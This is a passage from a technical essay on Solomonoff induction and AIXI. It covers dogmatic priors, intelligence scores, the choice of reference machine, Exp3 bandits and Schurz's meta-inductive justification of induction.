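The dogmatic prior doesn't always prevent success. Suppose an agent must predict a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each wrong one. If π gets every third bit right, an agent with a long horizon can follow π forever and average 1/3, which is worse than guessing at random. Leike and Hutter note that an agent that cares only about the next reward does succeed at this task, because it is too "hedonistic" for any threat of hell to deter it.

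This explanation doesn't quite fit the construction, because ν already gives reward 0 at the departing step itself. An agent that looked only one step ahead would ignore hell if it began a step later, but here even that agent has a reason not to depart. In the example where A gave reward 0.9 and B gave 0.1, an agent that cares only about the next reward still compares an expected 0.1 from B with 0.0089 from A, so it stays with B for ever.

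The short-sighted agent succeeds at sequence prediction because π gives the wrong answer at about two steps in three, and the reward for a wrong answer is exactly 0. Once ξ has learned the sequence, the expected reward under ξ for following π at those steps is almost 0. An agent that averages over future rewards still expects 1/3 from following π, but one that considers only the next reward expects roughly 0 from following π and 0.0099 from departing. It therefore departs, gives the right answer and receives a reward, which refutes ν.

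The same reasoning limits the number of errors. Suppose the sequence follows a deterministic rule, and let w be the prior weight of the environment that rewards correct predictions of it. Whenever the short-sighted agent gives a wrong answer, it must have expected at least as much reward from that answer as from the right one. Hypotheses with a total prior weight of at least w must therefore have predicted a reward for the wrong answer, and the reward of 0 rules them out. Since the weights sum to at most 1, the agent makes fewer than 1/w errors.

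The agent eventually succeeds, but the guarantee is weak. If ξ gives the true environment a weight of 2^-20 and ε is 0.01, the limit is about 106 million errors. A learner that only predicts the next bit, and gives the true rule the same weight, can assign the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 26 times.

### Why AIXI has no invariance theorem

For prediction, changing the universal machine changes the total loss by at most a constant. The dogmatic prior satisfies this bound because ξ′ is always at least ε/2 times ξ. On any history, a learner that predicts with ξ′ therefore loses at most log₂(200), or about 7.6, bits more than one that predicts with ξ. The extra loss is even smaller along π, because the two mixtures make identical predictions there after rescaling.

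But an agent that acts on ξ′ in the example gets a reward of 0.1 at each step when it could get 0.9, so no constant bounds its total loss. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, even though the two machines can be close in the usual sense. With ε = 0.01, a seven-bit interpreter is enough to run the old machine's programs on the new one.

The theorem for prediction relies on the learner seeing the next bit regardless of what it predicted. The two agents here disagree only about what would happen if they departed from π, and the dogmatic agent never does. Its prior can therefore be very close to a good one on all observed data and still lead to a completely different choice.

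Leike adds a third bad prior, aimed at AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs that come with a formal proof that they never overestimate their expected reward. Leike constructs a machine that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic while it runs other programs. If it found one, it would output an impossibly high reward estimate. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so the machine computes exactly what an ordinary one does and differs only in what can be proved about it. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so no program on this machine has the proof AIXItl requires. AIXItl therefore has no programs to choose from and takes no action.

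### What the agent still learns

The on-policy convergence theorem still applies to a dogmatic agent, so the agent learns to predict its own rewards correctly. In the example, it is wrong only about A.

No prior over ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states can do this kind of lasting damage. In a Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the action. In an ergodic one, the agent eventually returns to its starting state whatever it does, so no mistake is permanent. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent with such a prior will eventually act optimally in all of these processes, provided that its horizon keeps growing.

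The horizon here is the number of future steps that carry nearly all the remaining discount weight. If the weight is multiplied by a fixed fraction such as 0.9 at each step, the horizon never changes. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)) instead, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. At step 201, the agent must look 19,899 steps ahead to cover 99 per cent of the remaining weight.

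Suppose the agent believes that taking A leads to a long corridor instead of hell, with 100 steps without reward before it returns to the start. With a discount fraction of 0.9, everything after those 100 steps is worth at most 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, so the corridor is almost as bad as hell. Leike points out that a dogmatic prior can therefore trap an agent with a bounded horizon even when every environment it considers is ergodic. With the growing horizon, the 100 steps carry about a third of the remaining weight at step 201 but only 1 per cent at step 10,000, so by then the agent gives up little discounted reward by finding out whether the corridor exists.

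The exception applies only if the true environment is ergodic and the agent's prior gives zero weight to every environment that isn't. Such an agent has ruled out hell before seeing any data, so the exception doesn't cover AIXI, whose prior includes hell by design.

Leike also warns that the more general theorem behind this exception has caused a lot of confusion because Hutter didn't state explicitly where the agent's history comes from. A Bayesian agent can learn to act optimally from a history with enough exploration, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent's own choices will produce one.

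### Every universal prior stops exploring somewhere

Avoiding strange machines does not solve the problem, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal under any universal prior, however natural. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, its value eventually approaches the best value possible given the agent's history so far. Hutter had expected AIXI to be optimal in a universal sense, but Orseau proved otherwise in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, five years before Leike and Hutter's paper.

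Leike uses on-policy convergence to prove a negative result about the agent. The proof uses an environment μ with two actions. "Stay" always gives a reward of ½. "Explore" leads through a series of steps with zero reward and then back to the start. This series is longer the later the agent explores, so that exploring at step t leaves at most 1/t of the value of the future.

Suppose the agent explored infinitely often in μ. At each such step t, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t, so by on-policy convergence the agent's own estimate of that value would also shrink towards zero. But μ is deterministic and the agent's observations never contradict it, so μ's weight never falls below its prior weight w. Since staying is worth ½ in μ, the agent's estimate of the best available value never falls below w/2. This is a contradiction, so the agent must stop exploring after some step t₀.

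Suppose a second environment is identical to μ up to step t₀, but exploring after that leads to a reward of 1 at every step. The agent has seen the same history, so it keeps staying and receives ½ at every step forever, while the best policy gets 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect": the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and exploring further isn't worthwhile.

The dogmatic prior can ruin an agent's performance in an ordinary environment from the first step, but only a peculiar machine would produce it. Orseau's result holds for all universal priors, though it requires the environment to change after the agent has stopped exploring. An agent with a sensible prior that settled on A at 0.9 could miss a later improvement in B, and no choice of machine removes every case of this kind. To avoid them all, the agent would have to explore more than its own expected reward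 justifies.

### The agent in the corner

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes a small simulation of an agent with a dogmatic prior. The AIXIjs program runs simplified versions of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. Most of its experiments used a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step, and each move between tiles reduced the reward by 1. A typical experiment averaged results over 50 runs of 200 steps each. The agent planned six steps ahead, using 600 random samples of possible futures and a discount factor of 0.99.

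Aslanides gave the agent a dogmatic prior, under which the tiles next to its starting corner were very probably traps. Falling into a trap would bring a penalty of 5 at every step forever, while waiting in the corner brought a penalty of 1 per step. The real maze had no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole simulation and collected no positive reward.

The agent's choice was reasonable given what it believed. In the online version of the demonstration, the probability of a trap is 99 per cent. Waiting for six steps gives a total reward of −6. Even if the only alternative to a trap were a dispenser on the next tile, moving would have an expected total reward of about 0.99 × (−30) + 0.01 × 450, or roughly −25.

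The outcome of this run follows from the prior by arithmetic, so the run illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. It also used a small set of possible mazes rather than all computable environments. Some of the other experiments are more informative about agents with ordinary priors, though the approximate planning makes them hard to interpret. In one, two agents that ignored reward and sought unpredictable observations collected more reward than the Bayesian reward-maximiser with the same uniform prior. They benefited because the dispenser was the maze's only source of noise. But exact planning with the same prior should have collected at least as much reward on average, and Aslanides could not explain the gap.

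*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) reports further results from the program. All the agents started from uniform priors, but their behavior still depended strongly on which mazes they considered possible. One version of the Bayesian agent knew the layout and was unsure only where the dispenser was. It stopped exploring as soon as it found one. Another version was also unsure about the walls and the number of dispensers, and it sometimes left a dispenser it had found to look for a better one. This second version explored more of the maze, but the thesis reports that it received a lower average reward than the first, while the paper reports a higher one.

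The paper also shows this second version in a larger maze, a 20 × 20 grid. The agent explored much of the maze but settled at a mediocre dispenser in the lower part and never found the more profitable one near the top.

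## Two searches for an objective standard: scoring agents and choosing a machine

The dogmatic agent does badly in one environment, where it collects 0.1 at every step when it could collect 0.9. Under its own prior, though, no other policy has a higher expected reward, so calling it a bad agent in general requires a standard that doesn't depend on anybody's prior. Some researchers have tried to build such a standard by scoring agents across all environments at once. Others have tried to identify a natural universal machine, which would give everybody the same prior.

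### A score across all environments

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals in many different environments, and they turned this idea into a number. In the version that Leike and Hutter use, the score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over every environment in the broad computable class, w is a universal prior, and V(π, ν) is the value of π in ν from the first step.

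This is the formula for a policy's value under the Bayesian mixture ξ before any data, so a policy's Legg-Hutter intelligence is its expected discounted reward under ξ. AIXI maximizes this quantity, so it gets the highest score whenever the test and the agent use the same prior. A variant of AIXI that minimizes expected reward gets the lowest score. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class includes one environment that always gives reward 1 and another that always gives reward 0, whatever the agent does.

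A class of only two environments shows why such a score might seem objective. In the first, action A always gives reward 1 and action B always gives 0, and in the second the rewards are swapped. The discount fraction is 0.9.

| Policy | Value if A pays | Value if B pays | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Score with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
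| Start with A, switch after a 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Start with B, switch after a 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The two policies that learn score higher than the two that don't under either set of weights. A learning policy scores at least 0.9 under any weights, because it loses only one step to a wrong first guess. People with different priors would give a good learner similar scores if every environment were like this, but the computable class also contains environments in which an agent loses everything by taking one wrong action.

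### Reversing the ranking

Leike and Hutter use an environment ν in which the first action settles the whole future. Say that A leads to a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and B to a reward of 0 for ever. They then mix ν with an ordinary universal mixture ξ:

ξ′ = 0.999ν + 0.001ξ.

The new mixture is still universal, because every environment keeps at least a thousandth of its old weight. A policy that starts with A scores 0.999 from ν plus a little more from ξ. A policy that starts with B gets nothing from ν and scores below 0.001. Only a policy that picks its first action at random can score in between. So an agent that takes A and then acts as badly as possible still outscores every agent that takes B.

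The designer of the test decides whether each first action leads to a permanent reward of 0 or 1. To make an ordinary AIXI fail, the designer finds the first action it takes and makes that action lead to the permanent 0. AIXI then scores below 0.001, while any policy with a different first action scores above 0.999. To make a favourite policy succeed, even "do nothing", the designer makes its first action lead to the permanent 1. That policy then scores above 0.999, which is within 0.001 of the best possible score because no policy reaches 1.

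We can also keep the test fixed and change the agent's machine. Suppose we list the action that AIXI's reward-minimizing twin takes after each possible history of up to 44 steps. The policy π follows this list and then takes action A for ever. Any finite list fits in a program, so π is computable, even though no program could compute the twin's actions in general. The steps after the 44th carry less than 1 per cent of the discount weight, so π scores within 0.01 of the minimum.

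If AIXI has the dogmatic prior for π, with ε small enough that it follows π for those 44 steps, it takes the same actions as the reward-minimizer. It therefore also scores within 0.01 of the minimum on the ordinary test.

Leike and Hutter also use the dogmatic prior to prove the result about "do nothing". On a test that uses the dogmatic prior for a policy, AIXI with that prior has the top score by definition. Since it copies the policy for as long as the designer likes, the policy's score must also be close to the top. This proof doesn't rely entirely on the first action. For agents with a finite lifetime, the indifference prior gives every policy the same score.

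One possible repair is to restrict the weights. Legg and Joel Veness suggested in 2013 that a test should use a symmetric prior, under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. A designer can arrange this by pairing each environment with a twin in which every reward r becomes 1 − r, and giving the two equal weight. Any policy that ignores its rewards then scores 1/2, because it loses in the twin whatever it gains in the original. This solves the problem with "do nothing", and with ν, whose twin punishes A.

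Symmetry stops the designer from favouring a particular first action, but the designer can still favour an arbitrary response to the first reward. For example, one environment gives 1 at the first step, then 1 for ever if the second action is A and 0 for ever if it is B. Its twin gives 0 at the first step, then 0 for ever after A and 1 for ever after B. If this pair has nearly all the weight, a policy that takes A after a 1 and B after a 0 scores about 0.95, and a policy that does the opposite scores about 0.05. The designer could just as easily have chosen a pair that swaps these scores.

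### Every policy is Pareto optimal

The weights cause the problem, so an obvious idea is to compare policies in each environment separately, without summing the results. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

In the class with two environments, this standard rules out "always A", because "start with A, switch after a 0" earns the same when A pays and 0.9 instead of 0 when B pays. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, whichever universal prior it uses. Leike and Hutter later showed that every other policy is also Pareto optimal in this class, so the 2002 result no longer counts as an objective point in AIXI's favour.

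The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a challenger does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then act differently after some history that both could produce. Take the shortest such history, and let μ be an environment that first gives the agent the observations and rewards from that history. If the agent then takes the action π would take, it gets a reward of 1 at every later step, and otherwise it gets 0 at every later step. Both policies earn the same rewards until their actions differ, so the challenger does worse than π in μ, which contradicts the assumption.

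Leike and Hutter call μ a "buddy environment". It is computable even when π isn't, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

In the two-action record, for example, suppose one policy follows the timetable for 200 steps and then takes B for ever, while its challenger follows the timetable and then takes A for ever. The buddy environment for the first policy reproduces the record and then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent takes B at step 201. With a discount fraction of 0.9, everything after step 200 makes up about 7 × 10^-10 of the value at step 1, so the first policy beats its challenger by that amount in this one environment. That is enough to protect it, however badly it does in other environments.

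The buddy environment needs only a finite memory, so Pareto optimality also fails to rule out any policy in many narrower classes. A useful standard would have to let large gains in ordinary environments outweigh a tiny loss in a contrived one, which requires weighting the environments. Hutter's "balanced" Pareto optimality adds these weights, but Leike shows that it amounts to having the highest Legg-Hutter score, so it depends on the prior in the same way. Standards that concern only long-run behaviour avoid the weights but require much more exploration.

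### Machines that imitate one another

If the score depends on the machine, perhaps one machine is a better standard than the others. Sterkenburg reports that many people regard the choice of machine as one of the main challenges for Solomonoff's theory. In the most ambitious attempt to remove the choice, *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to derive each machine's weight from the machines themselves.

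Müller starts with a string s of a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal machine, which he calls U_nice, almost certainly has no short program for s and gives it a probability of about 2^(-1,000,000). He then defines U_bad, which prints s if its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, U_bad runs the rest as U_nice would. U_bad is also universal, but it gives s a probability of at least one half.

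Most people would call U_bad unnatural, and Müller noticed a way to express this mathematically. U_bad can imitate U_nice using a single bit, but U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad, because those bits have to specify s. Perhaps unnatural machines are in general the ones that other machines need many bits to imitate.

He turned this into a random walk. The walk starts at any universal machine, which reads a random bit. The machine will then treat its remaining input as some machine would from the beginning, and the walk moves to that machine. If one of the two bits would lead to a machine that isn't universal, the walk takes the other bit. The walk gets from U_bad to U_nice in one step, but it can return only by drawing about a million particular bits in a row.

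If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would be natural weights, because they wouldn't depend on where the walk started. Averaging the machines' priors with these weights would give a single prior for everyone.

Müller proved that the walk doesn't settle down. He constructed an endless series of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, which he compares to a computer virus. Machine M_i reads i bits. If they are all 0, it behaves like an ordinary universal machine from then on. Otherwise it turns into M_(i+1), which reads i + 1 bits. The walk leaves M₁'s series with probability 1/2 at the first stage, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on. The probability that it never leaves is

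1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289.

A walk that reaches M₁ therefore has at least a 29 per cent chance of never coming back. Because the walk can also get from any universal machine to any other, every machine's long-run share is zero. These shares can't serve as weights, because weights have to sum to 1.

Restricting the set of machines can ensure that the shares exist. In Müller's example, every machine in the set switches to one home machine whenever a particular string, say of ten bits, appears in its input. The walk then keeps returning to the home machine, so the shares exist, and the home machine's share is at least 1/1024. But someone has to choose the home machine and the string, and different choices give different weights.

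He also gives a deeper reason for the failure. A rule can give every string a new name, with no two strings sharing one. Applying the rule to a machine's output produces another machine, and two renamed machines can imitate each other exactly as easily as the originals, so the walk behaves the same way after renaming. If some restricted set of machines has well-behaved weights, the set of their renamed versions has the same weights, and nothing in the mathematics favours one set over the other.

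Machine W, which inverts every bit after the 200th, is a renamed version of machine U in this sense. U and W would get the same weight in any set that contains the renamed version of each of its members. So even if the walk had converged, it would not have favored U over W.

Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because renaming is always possible. For example, a physicist who describes a box of gas as a string of bits can list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and the choice can change which states count as simple. His theorems cover the random walk, and he argues for the general conclusion but does not prove it. That conclusion seems right for any method that considers only how machines relate to one another. Someone could still call a machine natural because it is easy to build from a few physical parts, or because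 its outputs describe things people care about. But those reasons rely on knowledge of the world, and the prior was supposed to come before that knowledge.

### Limits on the length of a compiler

A more modest proposal is to pick a sensible reference machine and accept any other machine that is close to it. Hutter suggested requiring the reference machine to have a short compiler for the new one, meaning a short program that lets it run the new machine's programs. Leike and Hutter consider also requiring the new machine to have a short compiler for the reference machine. Together, the two requirements would exclude U_bad and any other machine with a long, complicated string built into it.

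They don't exclude the machines that ruin AIXI. Leike gives upper bounds on both lengths for his three bad priors. The third prior is aimed at AIXItl and uses a machine that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic.

| Bad prior | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs on the bad machine | What the ordinary machine must describe to run the bad one's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, for a lifetime of m steps | m | itself and the number m |
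| Dogmatic, for a policy π and a number ε | about −log₂ ε | itself, π and ε |
| Contradiction search | 0 | itself and the axioms of arithmetic |

The test counts somewhat against the indifference prior, since an agent that lives for a million steps needs a million-bit compiler. It counts very little against the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, the compiler takes 7 bits in the first direction, and in the other direction a policy such as "do nothing" and a number such as 1/100 both have very short descriptions. The contradiction search requires no compiler bits in the first direction.

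A stricter limit on compiler length wouldn't help much. With ε = 1/8, the compiler takes about 3 bits, and the agent still follows π whenever π's expected reward under the ordinary mixture is above 1/8. A limit of 2 bits would presumably rule out nearly every pair of programming languages in use. A short compiler keeps two machines' total prediction losses close, but the harm from the dogmatic prior comes from actions the agent never tries.

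The test also needs a reference machine. If that machine is dogmatic, the test will readily accept other dogmatic machines with similar policies. Leike and Hutter point out that requiring short compilers only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine.

### Using an ordinary programming language

People who discuss universal priors often imagine something like Python as the machine. There is a good case for this. Nobody designed Python with the two-action record in mind, or to make an agent follow a particular policy, so it is unlikely to contain a trick like the one in W. Interpreters between common languages are also fairly short, so the choice among them probably matters very little for predictions based on a lot of data.

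A person might pick Python because the known laws of physics seem to fit into a fairly short program. People learned this by observing the world, so that person is choosing the prior after looking at some of the data. This may be perfectly sensible, but it relies on earlier inductive reasoning, which needed a prior of its own.

The case is weaker for an agent because it is harder to say how an ordinary language treats untried actions. A program that gives 0 for ever once the agent takes B is about as long as one that gives 1 for ever, so their effects might roughly cancel. Programs that crash could upset this balance. In Leike and Hutter's framework, an environment can stop, and the missing rewards then count as 0. A program that crashes on an unexpected action is therefore a trap, and it is shorter because it leaves out the code for handling that action. If handling B takes 10 extra bits,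 the version that crashes gets 1,024 times as much weight.

On the other hand, a program that ignores the agent's actions may be shorter still, and it gives the agent no reason to avoid B. No proof shows how these effects balance in Python or any other language. An ordinary language probably avoids the worst cases, since someone has to construct those deliberately, but this is a judgement about how people design languages. Even if it is correct, Orseau's result still holds that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal under any universal prior.

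### Sharing a machine, averaging over machines, or ignoring them

Recent proposals are mostly attempts to manage without a uniquely natural machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everybody agree on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people settle on because it stands out. People could still write in their favourite languages. The interpreters for those languages would go into a separate store of personal information, along with whatever else each person knows, and the paper's error bounds show the influence of this store explicitly.

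Agreeing on a shared machine is much easier than proving that one is right. With a shared machine, the unspecified constants in the theorems become small numbers that are the same for everyone, and any remaining disagreement is explicit. But the paper also notes that a shared machine with a finite store of personal information is equivalent to some other machine without the store. A person whose store contains the instruction "invert everything after bit 200" is in effect using W. The shared machine makes it easier to see where two people differ at step 201, but it doesn't determine which of them should change.

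Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proposes a hyperprior, a prior over the machines themselves, whose weights shift with the data. Suppose it gives half its weight to U and half to W. The two-action record doesn't change these weights, because U and W differ only after step 200. They make opposite, equally confident predictions for step 201, so the learner gives A exactly a one-half chance of giving a reward.

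The proposal does better when there are other records to learn from. If the learner has seen one other record in which the pattern continued past step 200, W's weight falls to about one in a million, and the learner gives A a chance of about 0.999998 at step 201 of the new record. Young proves that if the sequences in a data set come independently from one source, the learner's total extra loss over all of them is at most the number of bits that correspond to the source's weight in the hyperprior. The average extra loss per sequence therefore shrinks towards zero as the data set grows.

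A learner can therefore improve its choice of machine with experience, but nothing fixes its starting weights. With weights of 0.9 on U and 0.1 on W, the learner with only one record would give A a chance of about 0.9 instead of one half. Young also proves that averaging over all universal machines yields exactly the same set of priors as using single machines. Every ordinary universal prior, including W's, is therefore an average over all machines under some hyperprior. Averaging rules out none of these priors unless there is a reason to prefer some hyperpriors to others, and Young describes it as only a partial answer to the problem of natural machines.

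Averaging can help an agent without any learning. In the example where A gives 0.9 and B gives 0.1, the dogmatic agent goes back to A if the probability of hell is below 8/9. So an agent that puts a little more than a tenth of its weight on the ordinary machine and the rest on the dogmatic one will take A and discover that hell doesn't exist. If it puts less than a tenth on the ordinary machine, it stays with B, and further rewards from B don't change its weights.

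The remaining proposal is to stop asking for predictions that depend on the machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026), an adversarial collaboration by people with opposing views, counts something as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine. One such prediction is that as a run of 1s gets longer, the probability that the next symbol is also 1 approaches certainty. Researchers in algorithmic information theory already state their theorems this way, so they would not have to change anything.

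These predictions are objective in the sense that no choice of machine affects them. But "long enough" depends on the machine, so the theory makes no prediction about step 201. A forecaster could decline to predict that step, but an agent has to take A or B.

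## Choice rules that state no prior

An agent choosing between A and B could follow a rule that assigns no probabilities to environments, instead of looking for the right prior. Some of these rules have guarantees that hold for every possible sequence of rewards. If such a guarantee also determined which action to take at step 201, the agent would not need a prior.

### An algorithm for hostile slot machines

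*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) considers a bandit whose rewards need not follow any statistical pattern. Before play starts, an opponent sets a reward between 0 and 1 for every action at every step. As in other bandits, the learner sees only the reward of the action it takes. The motivating example is a sender who repeatedly chooses among routes through a communication network whose transmission costs follow no fixed distribution.

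A deterministic learner can do terribly here, because an opponent who knows its rule can put a 0 wherever the learner is about to go and a 1 everywhere else. As *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) points out, any useful guarantee therefore requires random choices. Exp3, the standard algorithm, starts with a weight of 1 on each of the K actions and repeats three operations:

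1. Take action i with probability p_i = (1 − γ) · w_i / (sum of all the weights) + γ/K.
2. Divide the reward by p_i to get an estimate for the action taken. The estimate for every other action is 0.
3. Multiply each action's weight by exp(γ · estimate / K).

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of choices that the algorithm makes purely at random. Dividing each observed reward by the probability of the chosen action corrects for how rarely the algorithm takes that action. If it takes an action one time in ten, the observed reward is multiplied by ten, so on average the estimate equals the true reward.

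Suppose A always gives 1, B always gives 0, and γ is 0.2. A run might begin like this:

| Step | Chance of A | Action drawn | Reward | Estimate | A's weight afterwards | B's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | A | 1 | 2.00 | 1.22 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.54 | B | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.54 | A | 1 | 1.85 | 1.47 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.58 | A | 1 | 1.74 | 1.75 | 1 |

At step 5 the chance of A is 0.61. The punishment at step 2 changed nothing, because the algorithm raises weights after rewards and never lowers them. B becomes less likely only because A's weight grows.

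Regret here means the total reward of the best single action over the whole run, minus the algorithm's expected total reward. Auer and colleagues prove that with a suitable γ, the regret over T steps is at most 2.63 · √(TK ln K), whatever rewards the opponent wrote down. For 200 steps and two actions, γ is about 0.064 and the bound is about 44. The 2012 survey gives a version with the bound √(2TK ln K), which is about 23.5 for the same case. No algorithm can improve much on this growth rate, because for every algorithm and every T, some reward distributions force a regret of order √(TK).

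If A always gives a reward and B never does, the bound of 44 guarantees that Exp3 will collect at least 156 of the 200 available rewards on average. Its actual loss is about 27. A learner that followed the Gittins index with flat priors would lose at most one, so in a world this simple Exp3 loses many more rewards because it guards against every possible opponent. In return, Exp3 with this γ takes each action at least 3 per cent of the time, so it would eventually try the good arm that the doubtful bandit learner never tried.

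### The bound and the next step

Suppose we apply these updates to the two-action record with γ = 0.064, as though the algorithm had drawn the actions itself. A's hundred rewards raise its weight to about 52, while B's hundred punishments leave its weight at 1. The chance of taking A at step 201 is then about 0.95.

But the theorem does not imply that we should take A. For a run of 400 steps, the bound is about 62. If we change the algorithm so that it always takes B at step 201 and ignores the result, it loses at most one reward, so the bound rises to about 63. Someone choosing an algorithm for its guarantee would have almost no reason to prefer the original, even though the two nearly always take different actions at step 201.

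The best single action can also be a low standard for comparison. If A gives a reward on each of the first 200 steps and B on each of the next 200, either action alone earns 200 rewards, and so does tossing a coin, on average. The bound guarantees only about 138, while switching at the right moment would earn 400. With γ still at 0.064 and the weights from the record, Exp3 would need roughly another 120 steps after the swap before B's weight matched A's.

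Auer and colleagues also prove bounds against stronger competitors. One algorithm competes with sequences that switch between actions, but its bound grows with the number of switches and becomes useless for a sequence that switches at nearly every step. Another has regret of order √(TK ln N) against the best of N strategies. This bound grows slowly with N, and is only about four and a half times as large for a million strategies as for two.

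Suppose the pool contains "always A" and "A until step 200, then B". Both give the same advice through step 200, so the algorithm multiplies their weights by the same factors. If they started with equal weights, it takes A or B with equal probability at step 201. If "always A" started with nine times the weight, the algorithm takes A nearly nine times in ten. Bayes' rule likewise preserves the ratio between two hypotheses' probabilities when both assign the same probability to the data.

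Exp3 does avoid a prior over environments. Nobody has to judge how probable any table of rewards is, and the guarantee covers all the tables. But somebody still has to choose the competitors and their initial weights before the data arrive, and at step 201 these choices can decide between A and B just as a prior would. (The guarantee also assumes that the learner's actions don't change the later rewards in the table, so it doesn't cover traps.)

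### Following the methods that have succeeded

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has used closely related mathematics to answer Hume. Reichenbach's defence, that induction succeeds if any method does, fails because nobody can rule out in advance that a clairvoyant would do better. Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, instead applies the argument to the choice among methods. His "meta-inductivist" gives more weight to methods that have predicted well. If a clairvoyant outperformed science, the meta-inductivist would soon copy the clairvoyant.

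The theorem concerns a finite pool of m methods whose predictions and past scores the meta-inductivist can see. Events, predictions and losses are all numbers from 0 to 1. The loss function must be convex, which means that the loss of an averaged prediction is never greater than the average of the separate losses. After n rounds, a method with total score S gets the weight exp(ηS), where η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)), and the meta-inductivist predicts the weighted average. Then, for every sequence of events,

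best method's average score − meta-inductivist's average score ≤ 1.77 · √(ln m / n).

With two methods and 200 rounds, the gap is at most 0.10 per round, or about 21 in total. The gap per round shrinks to zero as the rounds go on.

Copying the method currently in the lead wouldn't work, because an opponent could make each method fail as soon as it took the lead. Averaging avoids this, but an agent can't take the average of A and B. Exp3 chooses at random instead. Schurz rejects that as an answer to Hume, because it assumes that events don't depend on the random draws. He instead imagines a group of meta-inductivists who divide themselves between the options in the right proportions. The group's average score is then nearly optimal, but this doesn't tell any one member which option to choose.

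Schurz defends ordinary induction in two steps. The theorem shows, without assuming anything about the world, that favouring successful methods is optimal relative to the pool. Experience then shows that scientific induction has predicted better than rivals such as astrology and prophecy, so people should favour it now. This avoids Hume's circle because the first step is a mathematical proof.

The swap at step 201 is a hard case for this argument. A method that extrapolates up to step 200 and then predicts the reverse has the same track record as ordinary induction. If both are in the pool, the meta-inductivist gives A a one-half chance of a reward. The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji suggested including every method that switches at some future date, since nearly all of them agree with induction about the next step. Schurz replies that this works only for methods that switch once. If methods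 may switch any number of times, half of them predict a reward next and half predict a punishment.

His own solution is to keep scores only for a few basic methods, such as "extrapolate" and "expect the reverse". This is enough to match every method that switches between the basic ones, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. "Extrapolate" has the better score on the two-action record, so the learner takes A. But somebody who thought in terms of "plus" and "minus" would count ordinary induction as the method that switches. Schurz responds by requiring "qualitative" terms, in Carnap's sense. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, calls this response weak, because critics had objected to Carnap's version from the start.

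Sterkenburg is otherwise fairly sympathetic, and thinks that the argument may come closer to justifying induction than any before it. He makes several qualifications:

- Long-run optimality alone doesn't justify any particular prediction. A method could predict anything at all for a million rounds, then copy the meta-inductivist, and still be optimal in the long run. The argument therefore needs the short-run bound.
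- Science must have a very large lead. Otherwise many weaker rivals could together outweigh it.
- The argument supports following induction for now, but not a policy of always following it. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, takes up a later challenge from Sterkenburg along these lines.

The short-run bound depends on the initial weights. If a method starts with weight w, ln(1/w) replaces ln m in the bound on the meta-inductivist's shortfall against it. Sterkenburg argues for equal weights because they give the best single guarantee that covers every method. That is a good reason once the pool is fixed, but the weight each method gets depends on how one counts the methods. Science gets half the initial weight if its only rival is "astrology", and a tenth if the pool lists nine schools of astrology separately.

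A real pool also grows as people invent new methods. Sterkenburg (2019), in a sequel to *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that allows for this growth. Schurz has a theorem for growing pools, which requires the number of methods to grow more slowly than exponentially, but the meta-inductivist's predictions still depend on which methods have joined so far.

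Bayesian prediction is a special case of this approach. With log loss, a learning rate η of 1 and equal initial weights, the meta-inductivist's weights equal the posterior weights of a Bayesian mixture with a uniform prior. A Bayesian interprets these weights as degrees of belief in hypotheses and Schurz interprets them as a record of success, but the predictions are the same.

### No free lunch

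The no-free-lunch theorems seem to show that every learning method is as good as every other. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a person who gets a bowl of oatmeal on three mornings and guesses each time whether it will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 rules for guessing from the previous days.

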